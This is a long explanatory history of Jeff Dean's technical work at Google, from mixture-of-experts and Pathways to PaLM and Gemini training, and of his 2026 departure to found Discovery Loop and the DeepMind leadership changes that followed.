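output = g₁ × (output of expert 1) + … + gₙ × (output of expert n)

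The gate sets *g* to zero for every expert it doesn't choose, so the computer can skip those experts. Suppose a layer has four experts with a million weights each. For one word, the gate scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the two highest. It converts those two scores into shares that add up to 1, here 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 73% of the first expert's output plus 27% of the second's. The layer has four million weights but uses only two million for this word, and the next word may go to different experts.

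In one set of experiments, Shazeer and colleagues used experts of about a million weights and had the gate choose four for each word:

| Experts | Weights in all experts | Weights used per word | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 million | 4 million | 100% |
| 32 | 32 million | 4 million | 12.5% |
| 256 | 256 million | 4 million | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4.1 billion | 4 million | 0.1% |

The models in every row used about the same amount of arithmetic per word, but the largest model's perplexity was 24% lower than the smallest's. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A model of this size also slightly beat the best earlier one after the same number of passes over the data. It trained in 15 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 59 hours on 32 for the earlier model.

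Sparse models are harder to train than dense ones. If the gate happens to send more words to one expert early on, that expert improves faster and the gate sends it still more, while the others learn little. To prevent this, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the experts' total shares become more unequal.

Another difficulty is giving each expert the large batches that chips need to work efficiently. If a machine processes 1,024 words and sends each to four of 4,096 experts, an expert receives one word on average. The researchers therefore pooled the words from all their machines, so with 32 machines each expert would receive about 32 words. Sparsity also doesn't save memory, since the machines have to store every expert whether or not the gate chooses it.

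Shazeer is the first of the paper's seven authors and Dean the last. Researchers had been combining experts in this way since the early 1990s, and the advance in 2017 was using thousands of them with little extra computation.

### The Pathways software

Dean's proposal called for software that could give different chips different work. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explained why existing systems did this badly. In most of them, every host (the ordinary computer that the AI chips plug into) ran its own copy of the same program, and all the chips did the same thing at the same time. This was fast because each host only had to give instructions to its own chips, but it was awkward for sparse models and for pipelines in which one group of chips handles the first layers of a network and passes the results to the next group.

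Pathways has a single controller, one program that tracks the whole computation and distributes its parts. The first version of TensorFlow also worked this way, but it had trouble with thousands of chips. If two consecutive steps were each split into 1,000 pieces, its graph could need a million connections between them. Pathways represents each step as one node, however many pieces it has.

A single controller also has to send its instructions over the data-centre network, which is typically about ten times slower than the link between a host and its own chips. Pathways hides most of this delay by scheduling work asynchronously, before the chips are ready for it. Suppose three steps run one after another on different hosts, and each takes 3 milliseconds to prepare and 1 millisecond to compute:

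- If each host starts preparing only when the previous host has finished its own preparation, the last step ends after 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 milliseconds.
- If all three prepare at the same time, the last step ends after 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 milliseconds.

With 100 such steps the times would be 301 and 103 milliseconds. The hosts can prepare early because the amount of data each step will produce is usually known in advance, though the data itself is not.

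Pathways also has to start groups of chips together, which engineers call gang scheduling. A TPU can't interrupt a computation once it begins. If two programs share two chips, and one chip starts the first program while the other starts the second, each chip may wait forever for data from its partner. Pathways avoids this by giving each group of connected chips a scheduler, which puts all the programs in the same order on every chip.

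Barham and colleagues reported close to 100% utilisation on 2,048 TPUs, meaning that the chips almost never stood idle waiting for the controller. To hide the controller's delays, each computation had to last at least 35 milliseconds on 2,048 TPUs, or 2.3 milliseconds on 128. Real models easily met this condition. Four versions of a language model, with up to 11 billion weights, trained exactly as fast on Pathways as on the older kind of system.

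The greater benefit was that a program could now use several pods, Google's large groups of directly connected TPUs. JAX programs had previously been limited to one pod. In a test with a 136-billion-weight model, two groups of chips linked by the ordinary data-centre network reached about 97% of the speed of a single group with the same total number of chips.

The software was less ready for the sparse models that Dean had proposed. When a gate decides during the computation where to send each word, the hosts can't know in advance how much data will arrive, so Pathways falls back on the slower method of preparing one step at a time. Barham and colleagues left a fast and convenient way to handle such cases to future work.

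The 16 authors are listed alphabetically, with Dean third and Ghemawat fourth, so the order doesn't show what either contributed. Pathways relied on Plaque, a system Google already used to pass data between machines in many of its services.

### PaLM

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, the first large model it had trained with the Pathways software. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) gave its size as 540 billion weights. Google trained it on 6,144 TPUs in two pods, more TPUs than it had used for any earlier model. The pods used data parallelism, as in Dean's 1990 thesis, and the chips within each pod also split the model between them.

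PaLM's training used 57.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, the highest figure for a language model of that scale. The 100% in the Pathways paper is the share of time the chips were busy. A busy chip can still do far less arithmetic than its maximum, for example because it's waiting for numbers from its own memory.

PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard language tests when given only a few examples of each task. It also solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems when given eight worked solutions, while children aged nine to twelve averaged 60%. The previous record was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had trained on 7,500 such problems and could use a calculator.

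But PaLM was dense, meaning that all 540 billion of its weights took part in processing every word. Narang and Chowdhery described its design as a "well-established recipe". Even specialists have confused PaLM with Pathways because of the shared name. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), for example, wrongly attributes PaLM's size to the sparsity of Pathways.

Dean's role in PaLM was advisory. Narang and Chowdhery thanked him as one of five advisers to the project, and his name is near the end of the paper's long author list.

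### How much of the proposal came true

Google carried out more of the 2021 proposal in Gemini, its next main family of models. *Gemini* (2023) describes the first version, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later one.

| Part of the proposal | PaLM | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for many tasks | Yes, with text | Yes | Yes |
| Several kinds of input | No | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video |
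| Sparse | No | Not stated | Yes |

By 2025, Google had a sparse model that handled many tasks and several kinds of input. Dean had correctly predicted this direction, although not all of it was his idea. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that one language model could do many tasks, and OpenAI was developing models that also handled images.

The most ambitious part, a single model for practically everything, was still a plan several years later. In an interview with Patel after Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, Dean and Shazeer imagined the whole company running on one enormous mixture-of-experts model.

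### The merger of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers feared it would take users away from search. They declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). At the time Google had two large AI groups. Google Research, which included Dean's Brain team, had invented the Transformer. DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but Alba and Love reported that people inside Google saw DeepMind as a lab whose ideas might have no direct use in products.

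When Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, Hassabis wrote that the company had to work faster and simplify how it made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). James Manyika, a senior vice president who already ran a group on technology and society, took over the rest of Google Research.

Dean therefore gave up both parts of the organisation he had led. The researchers he had managed now worked for Hassabis or Manyika, who took over hiring and promotion decisions. In return, as chief scientist to both labs, Dean gained a formal say in DeepMind's research for the first time. Pichai and Hassabis announced that he would help set the direction of research "alongside" Hassabis, but didn't explain who would decide if the two disagreed.

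Claims that Google sidelined Dean in the merger are only rumour. He lost power when he gave up his large teams, but the unnamed people who told Alba and Love about this also said that he would help both labs develop more capable systems. Google also gave him the important assignment of leading the multimodal models that became Gemini.

### Co-leading Gemini

Dean led Gemini with Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher who had earlier worked at Google Brain and written the distillation paper with Dean and Hinton. This put one person from each of the merged labs in charge, probably on purpose. Shazeer became the third co-lead after rejoining Google in 2024.

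The third-party copy of Dean's CV lists the post as "overall co-technical lead", so he shared responsibility for designing and training the models, while Hassabis ran the lab.

Other people did much of the detailed work. The *Gemini* report lists more than 30 people who led or co-led areas such as text, vision, training data and safety. Two of the four infrastructure leads, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, had worked with Dean on the Pathways software. It also names Olcan Sercinoglu, who led product work on the Gemini app and had helped write MapReduce's task-assignment software two decades earlier.

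Neither Gemini report attributes particular technical decisions to Dean. The clearest trace of his earlier work is in how Google trained the models.

### Training Gemini with Pathways and TPUs

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini 1.0, on TPUs in several data centres. The chips came in groups of 4,096, which optical switches could rearrange in about ten seconds. The team kept a few blocks of 64 chips in reserve in each group to replace faulty ones. Google split the model across the chips within each group, and the groups trained in sync on different examples. Pathways and JAX let a single Python program direct the whole run.

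Something often breaks in a training run of this size. The usual precaution is to save checkpoints to disk, as Dean and Ghemawat had done with Google's crawler. Gemini's engineers found this too slow, so they kept extra copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines and recovered from one of those after a failure. The share of time spent on useful new training steps rose from 85% to 97%.

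Every week or two, a chip produced a wrong result without reporting an error. Faulty memory had caused a similar problem in 2000, when it scrambled Google's search index. The engineers made training repeatable down to the last bit, so they could rerun a suspicious step and compare the results.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs each, and hardware failures interrupted the training several times an hour. Under the older method, each interruption meant waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines, so three an hour would waste at least half the time. The new system pauses for tens of seconds, then continues without the affected group of chips at about 97% of full speed. Three 30-second pauses would waste 2.5% of an hour.

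The engineers could now take minutes instead of hours to find a chip that gave wrong results, by repeating the step and comparing checksums from each chip. They repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and the hardware was at fault in 6% of those cases, or about one step in 6,700 overall. According to *Gemini 2.5*, both improvements were relatively easy to build because Pathways has a single controller with a view of the whole system.

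The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats needed while correcting problems with the model, so roughly 89% of the time went to new steps. That is lower than the 97% for Gemini 1.0, but the two teams may have counted repeats differently.

### From Gemini 3 to the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google caught up with OpenAI in late 2025. Nolan reported that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and that OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis tests AI models, said Google's model was the best in the world "for a brief moment".

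The next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late. Many people had expected Google to release it at its developer conference in May 2026. Google presented the model there but promised to release it in June, then missed that target and another in mid-July.

On 16 July Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, especially at programming. The report drew on ten current and former employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a summary on a Chinese technology site. In late June Google had updated Gemini's training data in the hope of improving its code, but the results were disappointing. Some of the employees also blamed the number of groups inside Google that had a say in each release, and the need to fit the model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent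 company, fell by up to 3.2% on the day of the report.

Nolan's article independently confirms Bloomberg's story, because it draws on separate interviews with three current DeepMind employees and one former one. A Google spokesperson also acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and at agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Other coverage that week, including PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) and Southern's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (2026), relied on the Bloomberg story and so isn't independent confirmation.

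Google's models had been getting better at programming. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 30.5% to 74.2%, and the score on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, rose from 16.9% to 82.2%. But one of the engineers told Nolan that in the summer of 2025, around the time Google published those results, the company was more concerned with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat than with programming. Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile concentrating on agents that write software, and those agents later became the basis for products that do other kinds of office work.

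As a co-lead, Dean shared responsibility for Gemini's technical direction during this period, but Nolan's sources didn't describe his part in the decisions about coding. Shazeer, the third co-lead, had left for OpenAI in June.

The delay had also begun to damage Google's reputation. Hsiao (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, wrote that investors and some of Google's own researchers increasingly thought it was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of July, Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, although Google had released three smaller Flash models and begun training Gemini 4. Its strongest available model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Hill-Smith thought Google could still do very well without the best model, because it also had its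 own chips, cloud service and products.

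## The departure of August 2026: the farewell message and the new company

While Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, two of Gemini's co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, were preparing to leave. On 25 July 2026 Dean spoke to 6,000 would-be founders in San Francisco at Startup School, an event held by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He hadn't yet announced Discovery Loop, the company he was about to found. According to *The Jeff Dean Canon*, Steven Levy opened his Wired article on the departures with this talk.

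Google announced the news 11 days later, on Wednesday 5 August, together with a new role for Hassabis. Dean's last day was Thursday 6 August.

### The last two days

The following week, at KDD, a data-mining conference in Jeju, South Korea, Dean showed an hour-by-hour timeline of his exit, according to WorldPing's *Tears, explosion of sad emojis*. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI described the timeline in detail in *《置身谷内》！Jeff Dean上顶会自曝离职现场* (2026). The times are in California's time zone.

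| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, early morning | About a dozen people at Google know that Dean is leaving |
| 8:30 | Dean tells 139 close colleagues on a video call |
| 9:00 | He sends a farewell note to Google staff and announces Discovery Loop |
| 14:30 | About 1,500 people come to say goodbye in a café that normally holds 300 |
| 19:00 and 20:30 | He goes to a yoga class, then plays in a football league match |
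| 22:30 to 2:30 | He answers 400 messages in his Google account |
| Thursday, 6:30 | He wakes up to 250 more messages and about 500 email replies to his note |
| 17:20 | He closes his Google laptop for the last time |
| 23:59:59 | He lists himself as unemployed |
| Friday, 0:00 | He becomes co-founder and chief executive of Discovery Loop |
| 11:45 | He speaks at Stanford, an appointment he had made months earlier |
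| 14:30 | He starts looking for an office and sees six in 80 minutes |

Dean stayed up to answer the messages because they would disappear when Google closed his account. He answered 400 in four hours. He would still have the email replies because he had copied his private address on the note.

On Thursday he posted a photograph of his badge and laptop, captioned "Turned it in…", and the post passed 2.8 million views, according to WorldPing's *Google's 30th employee Jeff Dean shows what he returned*. Some people were surprised that the laptop was a Chromebook, Google's cheaper alternative to a Mac or Windows computer. Dean explained that he often ran to and from work and didn't want to carry a computer, so he kept one at home and one in the office, and he had thought two Macs would be too expensive.

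At Stanford on Friday, Dean joked that he had been unemployed for exactly one second, ifeng (凤凰网) reported. His work on the new company overlapped with his job at Google, because he had already shown investors his plans and Alphabet had agreed to invest.

### The farewell message

Dean posted his farewell on X on 5 August. It consists of a short introduction for the public and the note he had sent to colleagues that morning.

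In the introduction, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces in part, Dean wrote that watching Google grow from 25 people to more than 190,000 had been "an amazing journey". In June, according to GeekWire, he gave a different starting figure, telling University of Washington graduates that the company had 20 people when he arrived.

Dean began the note by announcing that he was leaving with Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le to work in a smaller setting on AI and automated tools that would speed up machine learning, science and engineering. He wrote that Pichai and Alphabet understood and supported the decision, and that he still thought Google and Gemini were very well placed. He chose email so that many colleagues would hear the news from him at the same time, before rumours reached them.

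In the second half of the message, Dean reviewed the main systems he had worked on, from search and MapReduce to the TPU and Gemini, and pointed out that 13 Google products now have more than a billion users each. He also recalled a running group, 18 office moves, visits to 29 Google offices on five continents, and cycling to Monterey for a company event. He invited colleagues in Mountain View to come to his desk and say goodbye.

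He thanked them, writing, "It has been an absolute pleasure to work with you," and described Google's products as among the most widely used and impactful of all time.

QbitAI noted that Dean said little about his papers and titles. He measured the 27 years mainly by how many people use the results. This suits his work, because most users never see the systems he helped build. But it is a very rough measure of his own contribution, since many thousands of people built those 13 products.

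The outlet also found no resentment in the note. Its summary includes nothing about the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, the colleagues who had left for competitors, or the disputes over Gebru's paper and the chip-layout method. People rarely raise such subjects in a goodbye to colleagues, and Dean had a practical reason to be tactful because Alphabet was about to invest in his company. The message is good evidence of what he valued at Google, but he may also have been dissatisfied.

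Dean announced the new company in a post for investors and future employees, and thanked Google in a later farewell message. Before the farewell message appeared, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* pointed out that the announcement neither thanked Google nor mentioned his 27 years there, and suggested that there might be more to his exit. The Decoder added an update after Dean posted the farewell message.

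### The reasons the founders gave

Dean wrote in the note that he was leaving because he wanted to work in a smaller setting. In his June speech, he had told the graduates that in software "small groups of people can build things that have enormous impact in the world". He had also encouraged them to develop tools that speed up scientific discovery, but gave no hint that he planned to do so himself.

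Dean may not have had a plan by then. He told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire. By 5 August the founders had a name, a pitch deck, two lead investors and an agreement with Alphabet. That was fast, but the four had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, and most investors would already have known of them.

The founders also gave speed as a reason in interviews with Wired and The New York Times, and said that large companies resist radical change. Axios interpreted Dean's remarks to the Times as meaning that he wanted more leeway than a public company gives. In July, some Google employees had made a related complaint to Bloomberg about the number of groups involved in each Gemini release.

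Google Brain had once been a small setting like this, but it grew to about 600 people, and Gemini had to meet the needs of many Google products. A separate company could start without those obligations.

凤凰网 reported that Pichai tried several times to persuade Dean and the others to stay, but it didn't name its source or describe what he offered. In his memo to employees on 5 August, Pichai wrote only that Dean "wants to try something new" and that Google was excited to support him. The two accounts are compatible, because Pichai may have wanted Google to own part of the new company even if he couldn't keep four of its best-known engineers.

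### What outsiders guessed

Others offered less friendly explanations. Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* suggested that Google had become more interested in selling Gemini subscriptions than in advanced research. Latent Space (2026) linked Dean's exit to other recent departures and the six months since the last Gemini Pro update, and wondered what had caused it. Search Engine Roundtable mentioned the same theory about the delays but was "not sure" about it.

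Fortune (2026) had better evidence, from three current and two former DeepMind employees. They attributed the wave of departures to large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. But they were explaining the departures in general, and only some of these reasons fit Dean. He didn't join a rival, and because he had joined Google when it had about 25 people, he probably needed the money less than most. Frustration is a more plausible motive, especially since he co-led a model that was behind schedule, though Fortune doesn't quote any of the five as saying he felt it.

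Siegler, in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, gave the simpler explanation that the founders wanted to try a start-up at the best possible time for one. He found the timing of the announcement stranger than the exit, and wondered why Google hadn't persuaded either Dean's group or Hassabis to wait a week or two. He thought the news might have been leaking, or Google might have wanted to get all the bad publicity over at once. Siegler used to work for Google's venture fund but wrote that he had no inside information. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the two moves weren't connected. The decisions may well have been separate even if Google chose to announce them together.

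Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop from the start and agreed to supply its computing power for at least the first year. Companies seldom do this for people who leave on bad terms, so of the possible explanations for Dean's departure, a serious quarrel fits the facts least well.

### The experimental loop

Discovery Loop's founders want to automate what they call the experimental loop, in which a researcher proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result and uses it to choose the next one. People have always done most of this by hand. They now use computers to run experiments, but they still decide what to try and evaluate the results themselves.

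The earlier network with a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10 can show how software does all four steps. Suppose a program has to find a better step size than 0.05:

1. It proposes four values: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
2. It trains the network for one step with each of them. The four runs don't depend on one another, so they can take place at the same time.
3. It compares the errors and finds that 0.1 did best.
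4. It proposes three new values near 0.1 and starts again.

| Round | Step size | Squared error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 31.36 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

In the second round the program finds the best possible value, 0.125, which removes the error in a single step.

Software has done this kind of search for years. One of the founders, Quoc Le, is known for his work on AutoML, in which programs design neural networks. The search whose carbon emissions Dean disputed in 2021 is another example. But in those projects, people first decided what the program could vary. Discovery Loop uses agents that can change the code itself, so an experiment could be a new training method or a faster file system. There are far more possible code changes than step sizes, and most are useless, so the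 agents need some judgement about which ones to test.

Automation saves time mainly between experiments. A researcher who starts a one-hour experiment every afternoon and reads the result the next morning completes five rounds in a working week. A program that needs almost no time to read the result and choose the next experiment can complete nearly 168 rounds in seven days. Dean's company also plans to run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would let it test more ideas in each round. It would still have to run rounds in sequence, because the best second experiment depends on the result of the first.

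### Why machine learning comes first

"Our general approach is to automate the experimental loop," Dean wrote on X. He thinks it will work in many fields, but the company is starting with machine learning.

The first reason is that a machine-learning experiment runs entirely on a computer. In many fields, Dean said, "you can fully computerize that whole loop". But an experiment with living cells may take two weeks, however quickly a program reads the result. If automation saves one day per round, each round is only about 7% shorter.

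Discovery Loop can also use its own results. *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes Dean as saying "we're going to be our own first customers" and reports his explanation that rapid feedback is the way to build something amazing. If an agent finds a better way to train models, the company can use it to train better agents, which may find further improvements. Siegler classified the company as working on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Its competitors include Anthropic and OpenAI, which have similar plans for automated research, far more people and more money.

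After machine learning, the founders want to work on hardware design, drug discovery, materials and clean energy. Their slides refer to the US National Academy of Engineering's 14 Grand Challenges, which include affordable solar power and better medicines. Dean expects the approach to help with important subproblems in nearly all of these challenges, but he hasn't promised to solve any of them.

Evaluation may be the hardest step to automate, because a program improves whatever it measures. Google's chip-layout method had this problem because its reward left out signal delay. A loop with a poor measure would repeat the same mistake thousands of times without anyone noticing.

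Large numbers of experiments also produce false successes. Suppose a program tests 5,000 changes that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce only once in 20 tries. It will record about 250 improvements. If it tests those again, about 12 will pass, and a third test will leave about one. Repeating tests is easy when each experiment takes minutes. When each one requires training a large model, researchers usually test ideas on small models first, and some ideas that help a small model don't help a large one.

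### A public benefit corporation

Discovery Loop is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It can make profits and pay them out like any other company, but its charter must name a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects.

Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company aims to "bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster", a goal so broad that almost any successful research would count. The company's legal form gives its directors some protection if they put the mission ahead of a higher profit, but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, and the law doesn't require an outside audit of the benefits the company delivers.

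The new company's investors are mostly venture-capital firms. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led its first funding round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet joined them. The round was still open when Dean announced the company, and he gave no valuation.

Dean published some of the slides he had shown investors, which founders rarely do. One gives the size of the teams he had led and lists people from the founders' Google teams who went on to start AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The slide suggests that Dean and his partners had worked with many of the people a new AI company would want to hire or raise money from. Dominguez went further and thought it explained why Google couldn't keep the four, since an employer's counteroffer can't match the ability to attract such people. But the slide was made to persuade investors, and many of the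 people it lists also had other managers and employers.

California's ban on non-compete agreements also helped, because it let Dean leave Google on a Thursday and run Discovery Loop the next day. In many other places, an employer can stop departing staff from starting a similar business for months or years.

### The first four months

On 2 December 2026 Dean reported that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion. Investors had offered more than the company wanted to take. More than 200 individuals also invested, including Dean's former Google Brain colleague Hinton, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet.

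The company had raised about $28 million for each of its 43 people. It will probably spend much of the money on computing, because running thousands of experiments in parallel takes a lot of chips. Thousands of people had applied within a day of the launch. Before they had an office, the founders held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly in a café. Three members of the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing, which Dean and Ghemawat shared for 2012.

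The team first built its own basic software, much as Dean and Ghemawat had done at Google. It consists of four parts:

- a version control system, which records every change to the code
- a distributed file system
- a scheduler, which decides when and on which machines an experiment runs
- a coding harness, the software through which AI models read, edit and run code

According to Dean, the team began organising its work around these tools within several days of the launch. The work on Bigtable took far longer, but Bigtable had to serve a large company reliably from its first day, while a tool for a few dozen experts can be much simpler. Programmers in 2026 also have AI models that write code. Owning all four parts is meant to let software write a change, test it, record the result and adjust the system without waiting for a person or another company's product.

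Dean also reported more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents tried to improve the company's models, its infrastructure and parts of future projects. That averages 42 a day over the 119 days since the announcement, or about one a day for each current employee. He didn't define a loop, so one could be a ten-minute attempt to speed up a single function or several days of training. He also didn't say what share of the loops led to an improvement.

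Dean's boldest claim is that the company is "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". At that rate, 43 people would do the work of 430, more than two-thirds of Google Brain's headcount at its largest. Dean based the claim on "various metrics" but didn't name them or the organisations he was comparing with, and he published no benchmark that an outsider could check.

The number of experiments per person is a weak measure because, if agents start experiments on their own, it rises whether or not the experiments are useful. The number of accepted code changes has the same weakness. A more convincing test would give Discovery Loop and an ordinary research team the same problem and the same amount of computing, then compare the quality of their solutions and the time they took.

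Even if the figure is right, automation may not be the main cause. The company has unusually experienced staff and a great deal of money per person. It also has no old software or billion-user products to maintain, work that takes up much of an engineer's time at Google. Dean gave part of the credit to a small, excellent team with the right resources and the freedom to build. This supports the founders' reason for leaving, but it makes the effect of the automated loops harder to isolate.

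By December, Discovery Loop had begun showing early results to a small group of companies. Dean did not identify the companies or the results, and wrote that the team was only "starting to close the loop".

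## Google's technical leadership after Dean, August to December 2026

Google reorganised the leadership of its AI work on the day it announced Dean's departure. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab from Demis Hassabis. Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June. Counting Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Google lost three leaders of Gemini within about two months.

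### Who took which post

| Post or rank | Before the changes | After 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind | Hassabis, as chief executive | Kavukcuoglu, as senior vice president |
| Google's chief scientist | Dean | No successor announced (Hassabis is chief scientist of Alphabet) |
| Gemini co-leads | Dean, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, with Shazeer until June | Kavukcuoglu |
| Senior Fellows | Dean and Ghemawat | Both have left |

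Dean's post appears to be vacant. Pichai and Hassabis named no successor in their messages to employees, and Google doesn't seem to have announced one since. Some journalists assumed that Hassabis had taken Dean's place, including Montti (2026) in *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*.

Hassabis's title is similar to Dean's, but his job is different. Dean was chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, according to SmarterX, and helped set the technical direction of both. Hassabis holds his title at Alphabet, Google's parent company. He advises Google DeepMind's leaders and works with Pichai on global questions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He also plans to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu has probably inherited more of Dean's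 work, since he oversees Gemini's development and is still Google's chief AI architect.

Sources differ on how many co-leads Gemini had. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026, Reuters) calls Dean and Vinyals the two original technical co-leads. *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a joint interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk, has four co-leads, including Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu. Of those four, only Kavukcuoglu is still at Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Google hasn't announced any new co-leads.

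Senior Fellow is a personal rank, so Google doesn't need to fill it when a holder leaves. Only Dean and Ghemawat held it in 2018, though Google may have promoted others to it since.

### How much Kavukcuoglu already ran

Kavukcuoglu had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep-learning team and led the work on WaveNet, a program that generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play Atari video games. In 2025 Pichai made him chief AI architect and gave him the job of building Gemini into Google's products. He moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

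By August he already had much of the authority that the announcement gave him. He had taken over supervising Gemini's development more than a year earlier, according to five people who spoke to Cai. Two of Cai's sources said Hassabis had handed responsibility for Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. The project's overall head therefore stayed when Dean and Vinyals left, which made the break smaller than it would appear from the list of departures.

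The reorganisation changed the lab's standing within Google. Kavukcuoglu runs the lab and has the final say on its major decisions, but as a senior vice president rather than a chief executive, and some employees told Axios they saw this as a further loss of influence for DeepMind. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Dean's last day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said several nontechnical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting from London to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu now works, and said the lab would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research.

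Having a single leader may help Google, because one person can settle disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders faster than four co-leads can. Two of Cai's sources thought that these disagreements and a shortage of computing power had left too few resources for improving Gemini's programming ability. Managers in Google's cloud division also expected the appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the limited supply of TPUs.

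### The other departures

Dean left during a summer when DeepMind lost several leading researchers. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June, the same week Shazeer left for OpenAI. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

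Famous names can be a misleading guide to a lab with thousands of employees. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports broader figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff, and may have missed people who publish little about their careers.

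Zeki found that DeepMind was still hiring more of these people than it lost, but by a much smaller margin:

| Lab | Period | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

The fall from 12 hires per departure to 2 is large, but the ratio alone can't show whether more people left or Google hired fewer. Halving hiring would halve the ratio even if departures stayed the same. The comparison with rivals is rough because their figures cover all of 2025, while DeepMind's latest covers at most the first two months of a quarter.

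Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and models that handle several kinds of input. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over the year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures. On those numbers, it ended up with more of them, though they made up a smaller share of its larger staff.

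The analysis provides little information about Dean himself because Zeki excluded executives. It also counts the departure of a project's leader the same as that of a new graduate. It is better evidence that DeepMind had a general problem keeping researchers, which began well before August. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, linked the problem partly to stricter rules on publishing. In 2025 the lab had introduced a six-month delay for publishing some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from using its results.

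### What Google kept

Google remains connected to Dean and Ghemawat through Discovery Loop. Pichai wrote in his message that Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, supplies its cloud computing, and will work with it on "a research framework for ML systems and related infrastructure advances".

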